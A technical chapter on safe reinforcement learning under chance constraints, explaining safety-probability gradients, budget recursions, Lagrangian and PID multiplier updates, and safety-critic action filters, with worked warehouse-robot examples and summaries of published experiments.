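The surrogate used in reinforcement learning lets a policy distribute risk unevenly across steps without explicitly allocating it. The penalty includes an equal share of δ for every step, but the constraint applies only to the total. A policy can therefore use its whole risk allowance during a short crossing of the picking zone if it takes almost no risk elsewhere. Discounting reduces the penalty for risk late in the episode, so training favors taking risk then, even if the return is no higher.

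### The gradient of the safety probability

An algorithm can also estimate the gradient of the probability itself, without the union bound. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived an explicit formula for this gradient, to their knowledge the first. Mestres and colleagues later obtained the same formula as a special case of the likelihood-ratio method, a 1990 technique for estimating gradients by simulation.

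Let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the safety probability is the average of G. Write θ for the policy's parameters and τ for a trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities:

$$
p_\theta(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).
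$$

A change in θ changes the safety probability only by making some trajectories more likely and others less likely. Using the identity ∇p = p ∇log p,

$$
\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}_\theta(\text{safe})
=\sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)
=\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].
$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting and transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's terms are left:

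$$
\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}_\theta(\text{safe})
=\mathbb{E}\!\left[G\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].
$$

This estimate does not require a model of the environment. Each term in the sum, called a score, is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely in that state. The estimate from a safe episode favours all the actions taken in it, and the estimate from an unsafe episode is zero. Over many episodes, the actions that more often lead to safe outcomes increase more in probability.

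The formula is exact on average, but a single episode gives a very noisy estimate. Suppose that the robot makes one choice, between crossing the picking zone with a 10% chance of contact and taking a detour without risk. It currently crosses half the time, and one parameter θ controls this probability. The score is +0.5 when it crosses and −0.5 when it takes the detour. A single episode therefore gives

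- +0.5 with probability 0.45, after a safe crossing,
- 0 with probability 0.05, after a contact,
- −0.5 with probability 0.5, after a detour.

The average is −0.025, so the robot should cross less often. The standard deviation is about 0.49, almost 20 times the size of the average, so it would take about 1,500 episodes for the average to be two standard errors from zero.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from G greatly reduces the number of episodes needed here. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the scores average to zero. With a baseline of 1, the estimate is −0.5 after a contact and 0 otherwise. The average is still −0.025, but about 76 episodes are now enough.

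Longer episodes make the estimate noisy again. Suppose the same parameter also affects 99 other choices between two equally likely actions, none of which affects safety. Their scores average to zero, but the formula multiplies the sum of all 100 scores by the same bit. Even with the baseline, the number of episodes needed rises from 76 to about 8,000.

Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that this noise slows training in long episodes and sometimes prevents it from finding a solution. Mestres and colleagues found that training on the raw indicator tended to stall, possibly because its signal is sparse. An early policy may fail in every episode, and the indicator then has the same value whether the robot was unsafe for one step or fifty, so it provides no information about how to improve.

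For their experiments, Mestres and colleagues therefore went back to the summed charge and smoothed it. An unsafe step costs the same as before. The credit for a safe step now depends on a measure h of how far the state is from the edge of the safe set:

$$
\text{charge}(s_t)=\frac{\delta}{T+1}\left(e^{-h(s_t)}-1\right)\quad\text{if } s_t \text{ is safe}.
$$

The credit is zero at the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, and approaches the full δ/(T + 1) far inside it. This pushes the policy away from the edge during training, even before a failure occurs. The smoothed charge is never lower than the original one, so the guarantee still holds, but the constraint becomes somewhat stricter. Without discounting, a policy that always stays where the credit is half its full value is allowed to fail in only about 2.5% of episodes when δ = 0.05.

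### Between a single step and a whole episode

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that gives the policy a bonus at each step if the last few states were all safe. If this window is only one state long, the bonus rewards each safe state separately, as the sum over steps does. Lengthening the window to the full episode makes the bonus depend on whether the whole episode was safe. Their algorithm increases the bonus's weight when too few whole episodes are safe and reduces it when more than enough are.

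They compared the three versions on six simulated tasks, in which a ball or a car has to run along a track, drive in a circle or reach a series of targets. Episodes lasted 200 steps and the required safety level was 0.95. Each cell shows the fraction of safe episodes near the end of training, followed by the return:

| Task | Single steps | Windows of six states | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
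| Ball, run | 0.60 / 373.84 | 0.87 / 379.93 | 0.61 / 3.14 |
| Car, run | 0.56 / 240.69 | 0.88 / 230.29 | 0.87 / 71.16 |
| Ball, circle | 0.63 / 103.30 | 0.84 / 142.89 | 0.81 / 18.05 |
| Car, circle | 0.75 / 54.94 | 0.82 / 63.69 | 0.96 / 26.88 |
| Ball, reach | 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 1.48 | 0.76 / −0.66 |
| Car, reach | 0.89 / 1.18 | 0.88 / 1.69 | 0.97 / 0.01 |

The whole-episode signal had the lowest return on every task, often by a wide margin. The six-state windows beat single steps on return in five of the six tasks, and on safety in five of the six. Only two of the 18 results met the 0.95 safety requirement. Both came from the whole-episode signal and had low returns, so none of the policies trained with windows met the constraint.

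The theoretical guarantee for the windows holds if the average number of windows containing an unsafe state is at most δ. An isolated unsafe state in the middle of an episode belongs to six windows, so when δ = 0.05 this condition would allow such failures in less than 1% of episodes, compared with 5% for the single-step sum. A longer window is therefore not necessarily less conservative, even though the longest possible one reproduces the chance constraint exactly.

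### Carrying the remaining budget

Lu and Yi recover a step-by-step structure without replacing the probability with an average. Their policy observes the remaining safety budget b as well as the state s. The budget, the state and the step number h contain everything about the past that matters for the probability of a violation.

Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the budget will run out, given the current state, remaining budget and step. If the policy takes action a, the cost of that action is deducted and the environment moves to a new state s′. The violation probability now is the average of the violation probabilities that could follow:

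$$
q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q\big(s',\,b-w_h(s,a),\,h+1\big),
\qquad
q(s,b,H)=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } b<0,\\
0 & \text{if } b\ge 0.
\end{cases}
$$

Here w_h(s, a) is the cost at step h, including any discount, and H is the last step. Once the budget falls below zero, it counts as a failure for the rest of the episode. The equation is a Bellman recursion, like the one that defines a value function, and an algorithm can solve it backwards from step H.

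Suppose that the warehouse robot has three moves to make and may bump into a shelf once. A second bump is a violation. A fast move causes a bump with probability 0.20 and a slow move with probability 0.05. The cost here depends on the outcome of the move, so the recursion deducts it separately for each outcome. If p is the chance of a bump,

$$
q(b,h)=p\,q(b-1,h+1)+(1-p)\,q(b,h+1).
$$

Consider a robot that always moves fast. Before the last move, its violation probability is 0 if it still has its allowed bump and 0.20 if it has used it. With two moves left, the probability is 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.04 if it has not bumped anything, and 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36 if it has. At the start it is therefore 0.20 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.104. The table also shows a policy that moves fast until the first bump and slowly afterwards:

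| Moves left | Always fast, no bump yet | Always fast, one bump | Slow after a bump, no bump yet | Slow after a bump, one bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.104 | – | 0.0275 | – |

With δ = 0.05, the robot that always moves fast fails the constraint. The robot that slows down after a bump meets it and still makes an average of 2.44 of its three moves fast. A robot that followed a fixed plan regardless of bumps could make only one fast move, because two would give a violation probability of 0.056. An average-cost limit based on Markov's inequality would be stricter still, allowing an average of at most 0.1 bumps per episode. Even a robot that always moves slowly would fail it, with an average of 0.15.

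The recursion also gives a violation probability after every move, whereas the one-bit signal shows only whether the episode eventually failed. In the example, the first bump raises the always-fast policy's violation probability from 0.104 to 0.36, so the effect of that move is known immediately.

Costs are usually not whole numbers, so Lu and Yi divide the budget into small units. They round the starting budget down and each cost up, so the calculation never misses a violation but can count some safe episodes as violations. With a budget of 1 and units of 0.1, three costs of 0.33 add up to 0.99 and stay within the budget, but after rounding they add up to 1.2. Units of 0.01 would avoid this error but make the table ten times larger. With 100 budget levels, the table for the warehouse, which has 266 states and 150 moves, would have about 4 million entries. A second safety cost with 100 levels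 would raise this to about 400 million.

The recursion calculates the violation probability of a given policy but doesn't find the best policy. Lu and Yi assume that a planner can find it, but don't claim that it can do so quickly. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they estimate them once and use the same samples to check every candidate policy, rather than collecting new episodes for each. This guarantee covers only deterministic policies and requires each action to have a limited number of possible next states.

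A second algorithm, for policies that choose actions at random, needs no table. The policy receives the remaining budget and the step number as inputs, and the algorithm estimates the gradient of the violation probability from sampled episodes, using the same scores as above. It builds on earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise. Training provably approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, but a better policy may exist, and the one found may still violate the constraint.

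## Weighing safety against reward during training

Making a policy safer often reduces its reward, so the designer has to decide how much reward to give up. The simplest rule is a fixed penalty, where training maximises the expected return minus λ times the violation probability and the designer chooses the weight λ in advance. Most methods instead adjust λ during training.

### Why δ does not determine the penalty

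Suppose that training the warehouse robot with weight λ eventually gives a violation probability of 0.30 − 0.025λ, or zero once λ reaches 12. A weight of 10 then gives exactly 5%. At that weight, avoiding one more percentage point of violations lowers the robot's return by about 0.1, so λ is the rate at which training trades return for safety.

The designer cannot work out the right weight from δ = 0.05. Doubling all the rewards would double the right weight from 10 to 20 without changing δ, and a different floor plan would change the weight too. If the choice is between a few very different routes, there may be no weight that selects the best policy.

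Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried the same fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. With a weight of 0.1, the humanoid still used 28.5%. The same weight cut the torque of HalfCheetah, a running robot, to 13.9%, but its return fell to about zero, from 2,990 without a penalty.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread across five simulated tasks. The largest penalty weight that kept the return above 75% of its level without a penalty was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

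### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The Lagrangian combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

$$
L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{return}]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{violation})-\delta\big),
\qquad
\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi,\lambda).
$$

The policy maximises L, while λ, now called the multiplier, minimises it. If the policy violates the constraint too often, the term in brackets is positive and a larger λ makes L smaller. If the policy is safer than required, a smaller λ does. This gives the dual update, also known as dual ascent:

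$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{observed violation rate}-\delta)\big).
$$

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations that rises when the policy is over its limit and can fall when it is safely below. Many methods use the value of a surrogate constraint in place of the observed violation rate.

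The policy takes time to respond to a new price. In the warehouse example, suppose that after each change in λ, the violation rate moves only half of the way to the level that the new λ would eventually give. With δ = 0.05 and η = 40, training goes as follows:

| Update | λ | Violation rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 15.0 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 16.5 | 4.4% |
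| 4 | 16.3 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 15.1 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 13.6 | 0.5% |
| 7 | 11.8 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 10.0 | 2.8% |
| 9 | 9.1 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.1% |
| 11 | 9.6 | 6.1% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 5.6% |

The first update raises λ to its correct value of 0 + 40 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 10. But the policy adapts more slowly and still fails in 17.5% of episodes, so λ keeps rising, to 16.5. The robot then becomes far more cautious than δ requires, which lowers its return. When λ returns to 10, the violation rate is only 2.8%, so λ keeps falling and the violation rate rises above the threshold again. The swings shrink over time in this example, but a designer who stopped training at update 10 would get a policy that fails in 6.1% of episodes.

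A smaller step size avoids the overshoot but is slow. With η = 4, the robot would still fail in about 12% of episodes after 12 updates.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes instability in training to a lag between the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training can be sensitive to the relative step sizes of the policy and the multiplier, and oscillation near the constraint boundary is common.

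An overshoot in λ takes longer to correct when the threshold is strict. The observed rate cannot be below zero, so λ can fall by at most ηδ per update. With η = 40, this limit is 2 when δ = 0.05 but only 0.04 when δ = 0.001. If λ is too high by 5, correcting it takes at least 3 updates in the first case and at least 125 in the second.

### Changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy

One solution is to give the policy time to catch up. The 2018 algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, reward constrained policy optimization, repeats four steps:

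1. Run the current policy and record the reward r and the safety cost c of each step.
2. Train a value function, called the critic, to predict the discounted sum of r − λc.
3. Adjust the policy to increase this value.
4. Apply the dual update to λ, using the sampled value of the original constraint.

The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the penalty weight λ slowest. The critic needs only a per-step cost as a guide, even though the original constraint may be hard to split into steps. Training provably converges to a policy that meets the constraint if, among other conditions, every policy at a local minimum of the discounted cost meets it. The proof does not show that this policy has the highest possible return.

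Tessler and colleagues tested a chance constraint on a simulated Mars rover that had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, with δ set to 0.01 and 0.5. Their algorithm learned faster and more consistently than direct training on the Lagrangian. On the six robots with the torque limit, it adapted λ to each robot, but three of the final policies slightly exceeded the 25% limit, the highest at 26.7%.

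### Responding to the current violation

The dual update adds up past violations, so a large early violation keeps affecting λ after the policy has improved. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as integral control. They applied the standard engineering remedy by adding a proportional term that responds to the current violation and a derivative term that responds to its trend.

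Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to chance constraints in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*. They first show that a common method, which penalises the square of the excess violation rate, amounts to proportional control alone, with the weight on safety equal to a constant K_P times the current excess.

In the warehouse example, a K_P of 40 would leave the violation rate stuck at 17.5%, where the weight is 40 × 0.125 = 5, just enough to keep the rate there. A K_P of 400 would be too strong for the policy to settle, and the violation rate would cycle through 17%, 9% and 4%.

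The proportional-integral method combines both terms. With v for the observed violation rate,

$$
I\leftarrow\max(0,\ I+v-\delta),
\qquad
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ K_P(v-\delta)+K_I I\big).
$$

Setting K_P = 0 gives the ordinary dual update with η = K_I. If K_P and K_I are both 40 in the example, λ returns to 10 at update 6 and stays there, while the violation rate approaches 5% from below. The second round of violations disappears, but λ first jumps to 20 because both terms respond to the large initial violation.

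Peng and colleagues therefore add a rule called integral separation, which slows or stops the accumulation of I while the violation is large. In their simulations, I doesn't change if the excess is above 20 percentage points, and it grows at 30% of the normal speed if the excess is between 5 and 20. With these settings, λ never rises above 10 in the example. However, the violation rate takes ten updates to fall below 6%, compared with three in the table above.

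On a car-following task like the one in the previous section, the method met both required safety levels, again 90% and 99.9%. Penalties with K_P = 12 and K_P = 80 met neither, and the ordinary Lagrangian method roughly met both but oscillated at 90%. At the 99.9% level, when training started from deliberately unsafe policies, removing integral separation produced policies that were always safe but had poor returns.

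The method was not very sensitive to its settings. Peng and colleagues varied K_P and K_I by up to a factor of four in each direction, as well as the slowed accumulation speed. Average safety stayed between 88.2% and 91.6%, although six of the 13 combinations were below the required 90%. They also ran a trained policy on a real wheeled robot, which avoided a moving obstacle in five scenarios. Five scenarios are far too few to test whether the policy met the 99% safety requirement.

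*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects this approach to an older optimisation method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. It also describes the approach's added term as a brake that makes λ rise more slowly when violations are shrinking. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) presents a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats the earlier updates as special cases of this controller.

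### Weighting by confidence

The updates so far treat the observed violation rate as if it were the true one, but a batch of 20 episodes gives only a rough estimate. Belzner and Wirsing base the weight on how confident the algorithm is that the policy meets its constraint. Their weight w applies to the return, and safety gets the rest:

$$
\max_\pi\ w\,\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]-(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{safety cost}],
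\qquad
w=\frac{\max(0,\ c-c_{\text{req}})}{1-c_{\text{req}}}.
$$

Here c_req is the required confidence and c is the current confidence. The algorithm initially treats all safety probabilities as equally likely, then updates this belief with the number of safe and unsafe episodes to calculate c. After 98 safe and 2 unsafe episodes, the confidence that at least 95% of episodes are safe is about 89%. If the designer requires 85% confidence, w is about 0.24. If the designer requires 95%, w is zero and the return has no effect on training until c exceeds 95%.

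Belzner and Wirsing compared this confidence-based weighting with a simpler version that uses the observed fraction of safe episodes instead. In a task where an agent follows a moving particle without getting too close, the simpler version was safer than required and earned less reward, probably because it gives the return full weight only when every episode is safe. If 96% of 2,000 episodes are safe and the requirement is 95%, the simpler weight is 0.2, while the confidence-based weight is about 0.87.

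The confidence is calculated from episodes run with policies that have since changed, so it is not a valid test result. In a second task, where the initial policies were unsafe, early failures lowered the confidence below what separate tests of the current policy justified. If a policy became less safe during training, old successes could make the confidence too high. Belzner and Wirsing therefore test the fixed policy separately. They have no proof that training converges.

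### Correcting each update

Mestres and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty weight by correcting each policy update separately. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, starts with the update g that would improve the return and finds the closest update ξ that satisfies a safety condition:

$$
\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert \xi-g\rVert^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\alpha V+\nabla V^{\top}\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le 0 .
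$$

V is the estimated constraint value, which is positive when the policy exceeds its limit, and ∇V is the gradient of V. The constants α and β control how quickly the policy may approach the limit and how large the updates can be. If g already satisfies the condition, the algorithm uses g unchanged.

Suppose that a policy has two parameters. Increasing the first raises V at a rate of 1, and the second has no effect on V. The return would improve fastest with the update (1, 1), and α = β = 1. The allowed updates then form a disc centred on (−1, 0), and its size depends on V:

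| Current state of the constraint | Closest allowed update |
|---|---|
| Some slack, V = −0.5 | (0.26, 0.63) |
| Exactly at the limit, V = 0 | (−0.11, 0.45) |
| Over the limit, V = 0.25 | (−0.37, 0.32) |

At the limit, the corrected update drops the unsafe part of the change and keeps some of the harmless part. Over the limit, it moves the policy back towards safety while still improving the second parameter. If V is above 0.5, the disc is empty, and the algorithm uses (−1, 0), which only reduces V.

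In theory, a policy that starts within its limit has a high probability of staying within or close to it throughout training, and a policy that starts outside the limit moves toward it. The size of any remaining violation depends on the number of sampled episodes and on any systematic error in the estimates. A designer who needs the constraint to hold exactly could tighten the limit by the size of that violation.

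### The humanoid and drone experiments

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real robots without further training. The return-improving updates came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained each policy with five random seeds:

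| Task | Safety requirement | δ | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 0.10 | PPO, PPO with a safety penalty, PPO with a multiplier, constrained policy optimization |
| Crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.10 | PPO |
| Walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balanced over the feet | 0.10 | PPO |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | PPO with safety penalties |

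The method from Mestres and colleagues had fewer violations than PPO in all four tasks, with a comparable return in walking and drone flight. In squatting, it was safer than constrained policy optimization and had a higher return. It was also safer than PPO with a multiplier, at a similar return. Mestres and colleagues plot the violation rates as training curves but give no final figures in the text, and they report no test of the finished policies against δ.

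In the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well as the method of Mestres and colleagues. The advantage of their method is therefore that the designer doesn't have to search for the penalty weight, which they found depended heavily on the task. In the drone task, larger penalties made PPO unstable. Their method also has settings, and one of them, α, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid, though they say the drone settings needed little tuning.

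The paper also acknowledges that its experiments did not meet all the conditions of its theory. They used fewer episodes per update and larger step sizes than the theory requires, and the errors in the estimates could not be tightly bounded. The height limit in the crawling task also changed during training, which the analysis does not fully cover.

The discount factor also leaves a gap between the theory and the experiments. With humanoid episodes of 500 steps (10 seconds) and a discount factor of 0.99, the correction factor κ from the previous section is about 30. The discounted surrogate with δ = 0.10 therefore cannot guarantee any useful limit on the violation probability. The experiments showed low violation rates, but the theory does not guarantee them.

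### Whether to finish on the boundary

A policy with a violation probability of 3% is safer than δ = 0.05 requires, and its return may be lower than the constraint allows. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest unconstrained return exceeds the limit on expected cost, the best constrained policy has an expected cost equal to that limit. The same idea works for violation probabilities if the robot can choose between policies at random before each episode.

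Suppose a cautious policy fails in 3% of episodes and has a return of 80, while a reckless one fails in 30% and has a return of 100. If the robot uses the reckless policy in 7.4% of episodes and the cautious one in the rest, it fails in 5% overall and its average return rises to about 81.5. The same argument applies to any policy below the threshold. It may not apply to a neural network that cannot represent such mixtures, so Fan and colleagues limit their claim.

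The algorithm removes the part of the return-improving update that would change the cost, then adds a push towards the limit from whichever side the policy is on. In the two-parameter example, removing that part changes the update from (1, 1) to (0, 1). With slack of 0.5 and a push of strength 1, the final update is (0.5, 1). An ordinary multiplier has no further response to slack once the multiplier reaches zero, but this push continues until the policy reaches the limit.

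Pushing a policy to use up slack in the cost limit can be counterproductive if a safer policy would also have a higher return. If the return-improving update were (−1, 1), the algorithm would discard the safer first component and still produce (0.5, 1), which raises the cost. Fan and colleagues note that using up slack improves the return only when reward and cost increase together. On the one navigation task they tested, their algorithm had the highest return of three methods and stayed closest to the cost limit, but they do not claim that this ranking would hold elsewhere.

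Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and reward the policy for staying inside the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, their algorithm, IP3O, adds a penalty of K times

$$
f(x)=
\begin{cases}
x & \text{if } x\ge 0,\\
a\,(e^{x/a}-1) & \text{if } x<0.
\end{cases}
$$

When the cost is below its limit, f is negative and acts as a bonus, but the bonus never exceeds Ka, so the policy gains little from becoming extremely cautious. Increasing a extends the incentive further below the limit. In tests with running robots, a = 0.1 gave higher returns but frequent violations, while a = 0.5 kept the cost within its limit with a reasonable return.

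The designer still has to choose K. Hazra and colleagues state that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if K is at least as large as the optimal multiplier λ*. This can't be true in general when K is larger than λ* and the constraint limits the return. At the limit, a small reduction in cost lowers the penalty by K times that amount but lowers the return by only λ* times that amount. The best policy therefore keeps the cost below the limit by roughly a·ln(K/λ*). If K is twice λ*, this gap is about 0.35 for a = 0.5 and 0.07 for a = 0.1.

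During training, the violation probability is only an estimate, so a policy whose estimate ends at the threshold δ can easily fail validation. The designer can instead train to a stricter threshold, δ − ρ, where the margin ρ allows for estimation error. A conservative surrogate constraint may already provide some of this margin. If the violation probability is known exactly, δ itself is the right target.

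## Restricting actions with an estimate of future risk

Penalties and multipliers lower the violation probability over many updates, so a robot can fail often before they take effect. A safety filter instead checks each action before the robot carries it out, using an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail later if it takes that action. A safety critic is a learned function that supplies this estimate.

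### Training the critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a neural network Q to satisfy a Bellman equation for failure. If I(s) is 1 when state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the equation is

$$
Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],
$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. An unsafe state has the value 1 and ends the episode. In a safe state, the risk of an action is the average risk of what follows it. Suppose that moving forward into the picking zone causes contact with probability 0.02 and otherwise leads to a cell where the remaining risk is 0.06. Without discounting, the risk of moving forward is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.06 ≈ 0.08.

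As in the discounted surrogate, the discount factor γ_safe gives later failures less weight. With γ_safe = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of only 0.12. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by weighting all failures equally, regardless of when they happen.

Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the next action. For each step, the algorithm calculates the right-hand side of the equation with a slightly older copy of the network, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Information about a contact therefore spreads backwards, first to the move just before it and then to earlier moves.

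The estimate also depends on which policy generated the data. If the data include episodes from an unsafe early policy, a safe action can look dangerous because unsafe actions followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which it was already restricting the policy. The critic needs examples of failure, so this stage takes place in an environment where failures are tolerable. The policy tries actions just below the risk limit so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. The trained critic then restricts the policy while the policy learns a new task.

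### Four moves and two limits

The filter sets the probability of every action with an estimated risk above a limit ε to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. This is called action masking. The table shows its effect on a warehouse robot at the edge of the picking zone:

| Move | Policy's probability | Estimated risk | Probability with ε = 0.10 | Probability with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
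| Forward, into the zone | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Left, towards a person | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, towards the perimeter | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Back | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

The average estimated risk is 7.5% without masking, 5.6% with the looser limit and 1.7% with the stricter one. The stricter limit removes the policy's most probable move, so the robot will probably head for the perimeter. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a similar change of route in a simulated world with lava pits.

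With ε = 0.005, no move would pass, so their filter would take the action with the lowest estimated risk, which here is moving back. In their experiments, such actions usually steadied the robot but kept it from earning much more reward in that episode. When actions are continuous, the filter samples candidates and masks the ones that don't pass.

Their safety guarantee requires an exact critic, trained on data that cover every state and action in the new task. Every safe state must also have an action that can lead to another safe state, and any action that can cause immediate failure must do so with a probability above ε. They made these assumptions for the proof but not in the experiments. While learning the new task, the agent in the lava world fell in 1% of cases. A four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the critic and roughly three times as often without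 it. In a third task, a robot hand dropped a cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unrestricted policy rotated the cube better.

### Comparing an action with a backup policy

A fixed limit can block every action in a state that is already dangerous. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, instead compare the proposed action with what a backup policy μ would do, such as braking. The backup policy takes over if

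$$
Q(s,a)-Q(s,\mu)>\eta .
$$

Here Q is the risk of taking the action once and then following the backup policy. Suppose a person steps out near the warehouse robot and raises the risk of all four moves by 0.20. A fixed limit of 0.10 would block them all. If the backup policy moves back and η = 0.05, the comparison still blocks forward and left but allows right and back.

The designer must know which states are unsafe and have a backup policy that is safe from the usual starting states, along with an estimate of its risk. The backup policy doesn't have to be safe everywhere or earn any reward. If failure is permanent, the violation probability with the filter in place is at most

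$$
Q(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\eta+\sigma}{1-\gamma},
$$

where σ allows for errors in the estimate and the violation probability is discounted. With exact estimates and η = 0, the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup policy. But with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the bound rises by 10 percentage points, because the policy can use the small allowance at every step.

Wagener and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. Across eight training runs, the method led to orders of magnitude fewer violations than constrained policy optimization and two methods with multipliers.

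### Planning ahead with a model

If the designer knows how actions change the state, a planner can check their consequences directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) calls its planner a safety guide. The policy proposes a normal distribution over actions, and the guide searches for the statistically closest distribution that keeps the probability of being outside the safe set below ε at each planned step. The robot samples one action from that distribution, and the guide plans again.

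The guide needs an exact linear model of the dynamics, a safe set with flat boundaries, and a smaller safe region in which the system can always remain. Under these conditions, the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps is at most εT. The model leaves out outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a slippery floor, so the chance constraint covers only the randomness in the policy's own actions.

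In a simulation of a small drone with ε = 0.01, the bound would have allowed 10,000 unsafe states in a million training steps. None occurred, partly because Pfrommer and colleagues had shrunk the safe set slightly to leave a buffer. The trained policy also completed its full 250-step episodes after they removed the guide. However, they reported the best five of ten training runs, so the results may be better than those of a typical run.

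### Limiting how quickly risk can rise

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, need neither a model nor a backup policy, only a signal that shows when a violation has occurred. They learn the current risk V(s) and the change in risk A(s, a) that an action would cause, and require

$$
A(s,a)\ \le\ F\big(\alpha-V(s)\big).
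$$

The designer chooses the tolerance α and a concave function F that is never larger than its input. If F(q) = q, this is the masking rule with a limit of α, because A is the difference between Q and V. A smaller F slows the rise in risk. For example, if α = 0.2 and F halves positive inputs but leaves negative ones unchanged, the next action in a state with a risk of 0.10 may raise the risk to at most 0.15. In a state with a risk of 0.30, the next action must lower the risk to 0.20 or less.

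The method first uses a policy trained with a multiplier to propose an action, then adjusts the action by numerical search until it meets the limit. The expected risk in the next state is at most α if the critics are accurate, the search succeeds, and the policy changes only slightly with each update.

On a real robot arm that picked fruit near a moving obstacle, the method averaged 0.24 collisions per episode over 50 episodes. The next best method averaged 0.88, and PPO without a filter averaged 3.6. The safer arm succeeded less often, in 62% of episodes compared with 86% for PPO. In a simulated reaching task, tightening α from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered the return from −138 to −196 but hardly changed the violation rate, which was already about 0.3%.

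### Risk at each state and risk over an episode

Limiting the estimated risk at each state to ε does not generally keep the violation probability of the whole episode below ε. In the earlier example, a five-step crossing has a 0.8% chance of contact at each step, or 3.9% in total. If the critic estimates risk as if the robot will switch to a backup policy after the next move, and that policy can always leave the zone without risk, the estimate is 0.8% at every step. With ε = 0.01, the limit allows all five steps, although the total risk of the crossing is almost four times ε.

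A critic that correctly predicts that the robot will keep crossing estimates a risk of 3.9% at the first step and blocks that step. If such a critic is exact and undiscounted, a limit on its estimate at the starting state applies to the whole episode.

Applying the same limit at every later state can be too strict. Suppose in one episode out of ten, a blocked aisle leaves the robot with only one way to reach its goal, a move with a 30% risk. If the rest of the route is risk-free, the overall violation probability is 3%, which satisfies δ = 0.05. A state-by-state limit of 0.05 would still forbid the move.

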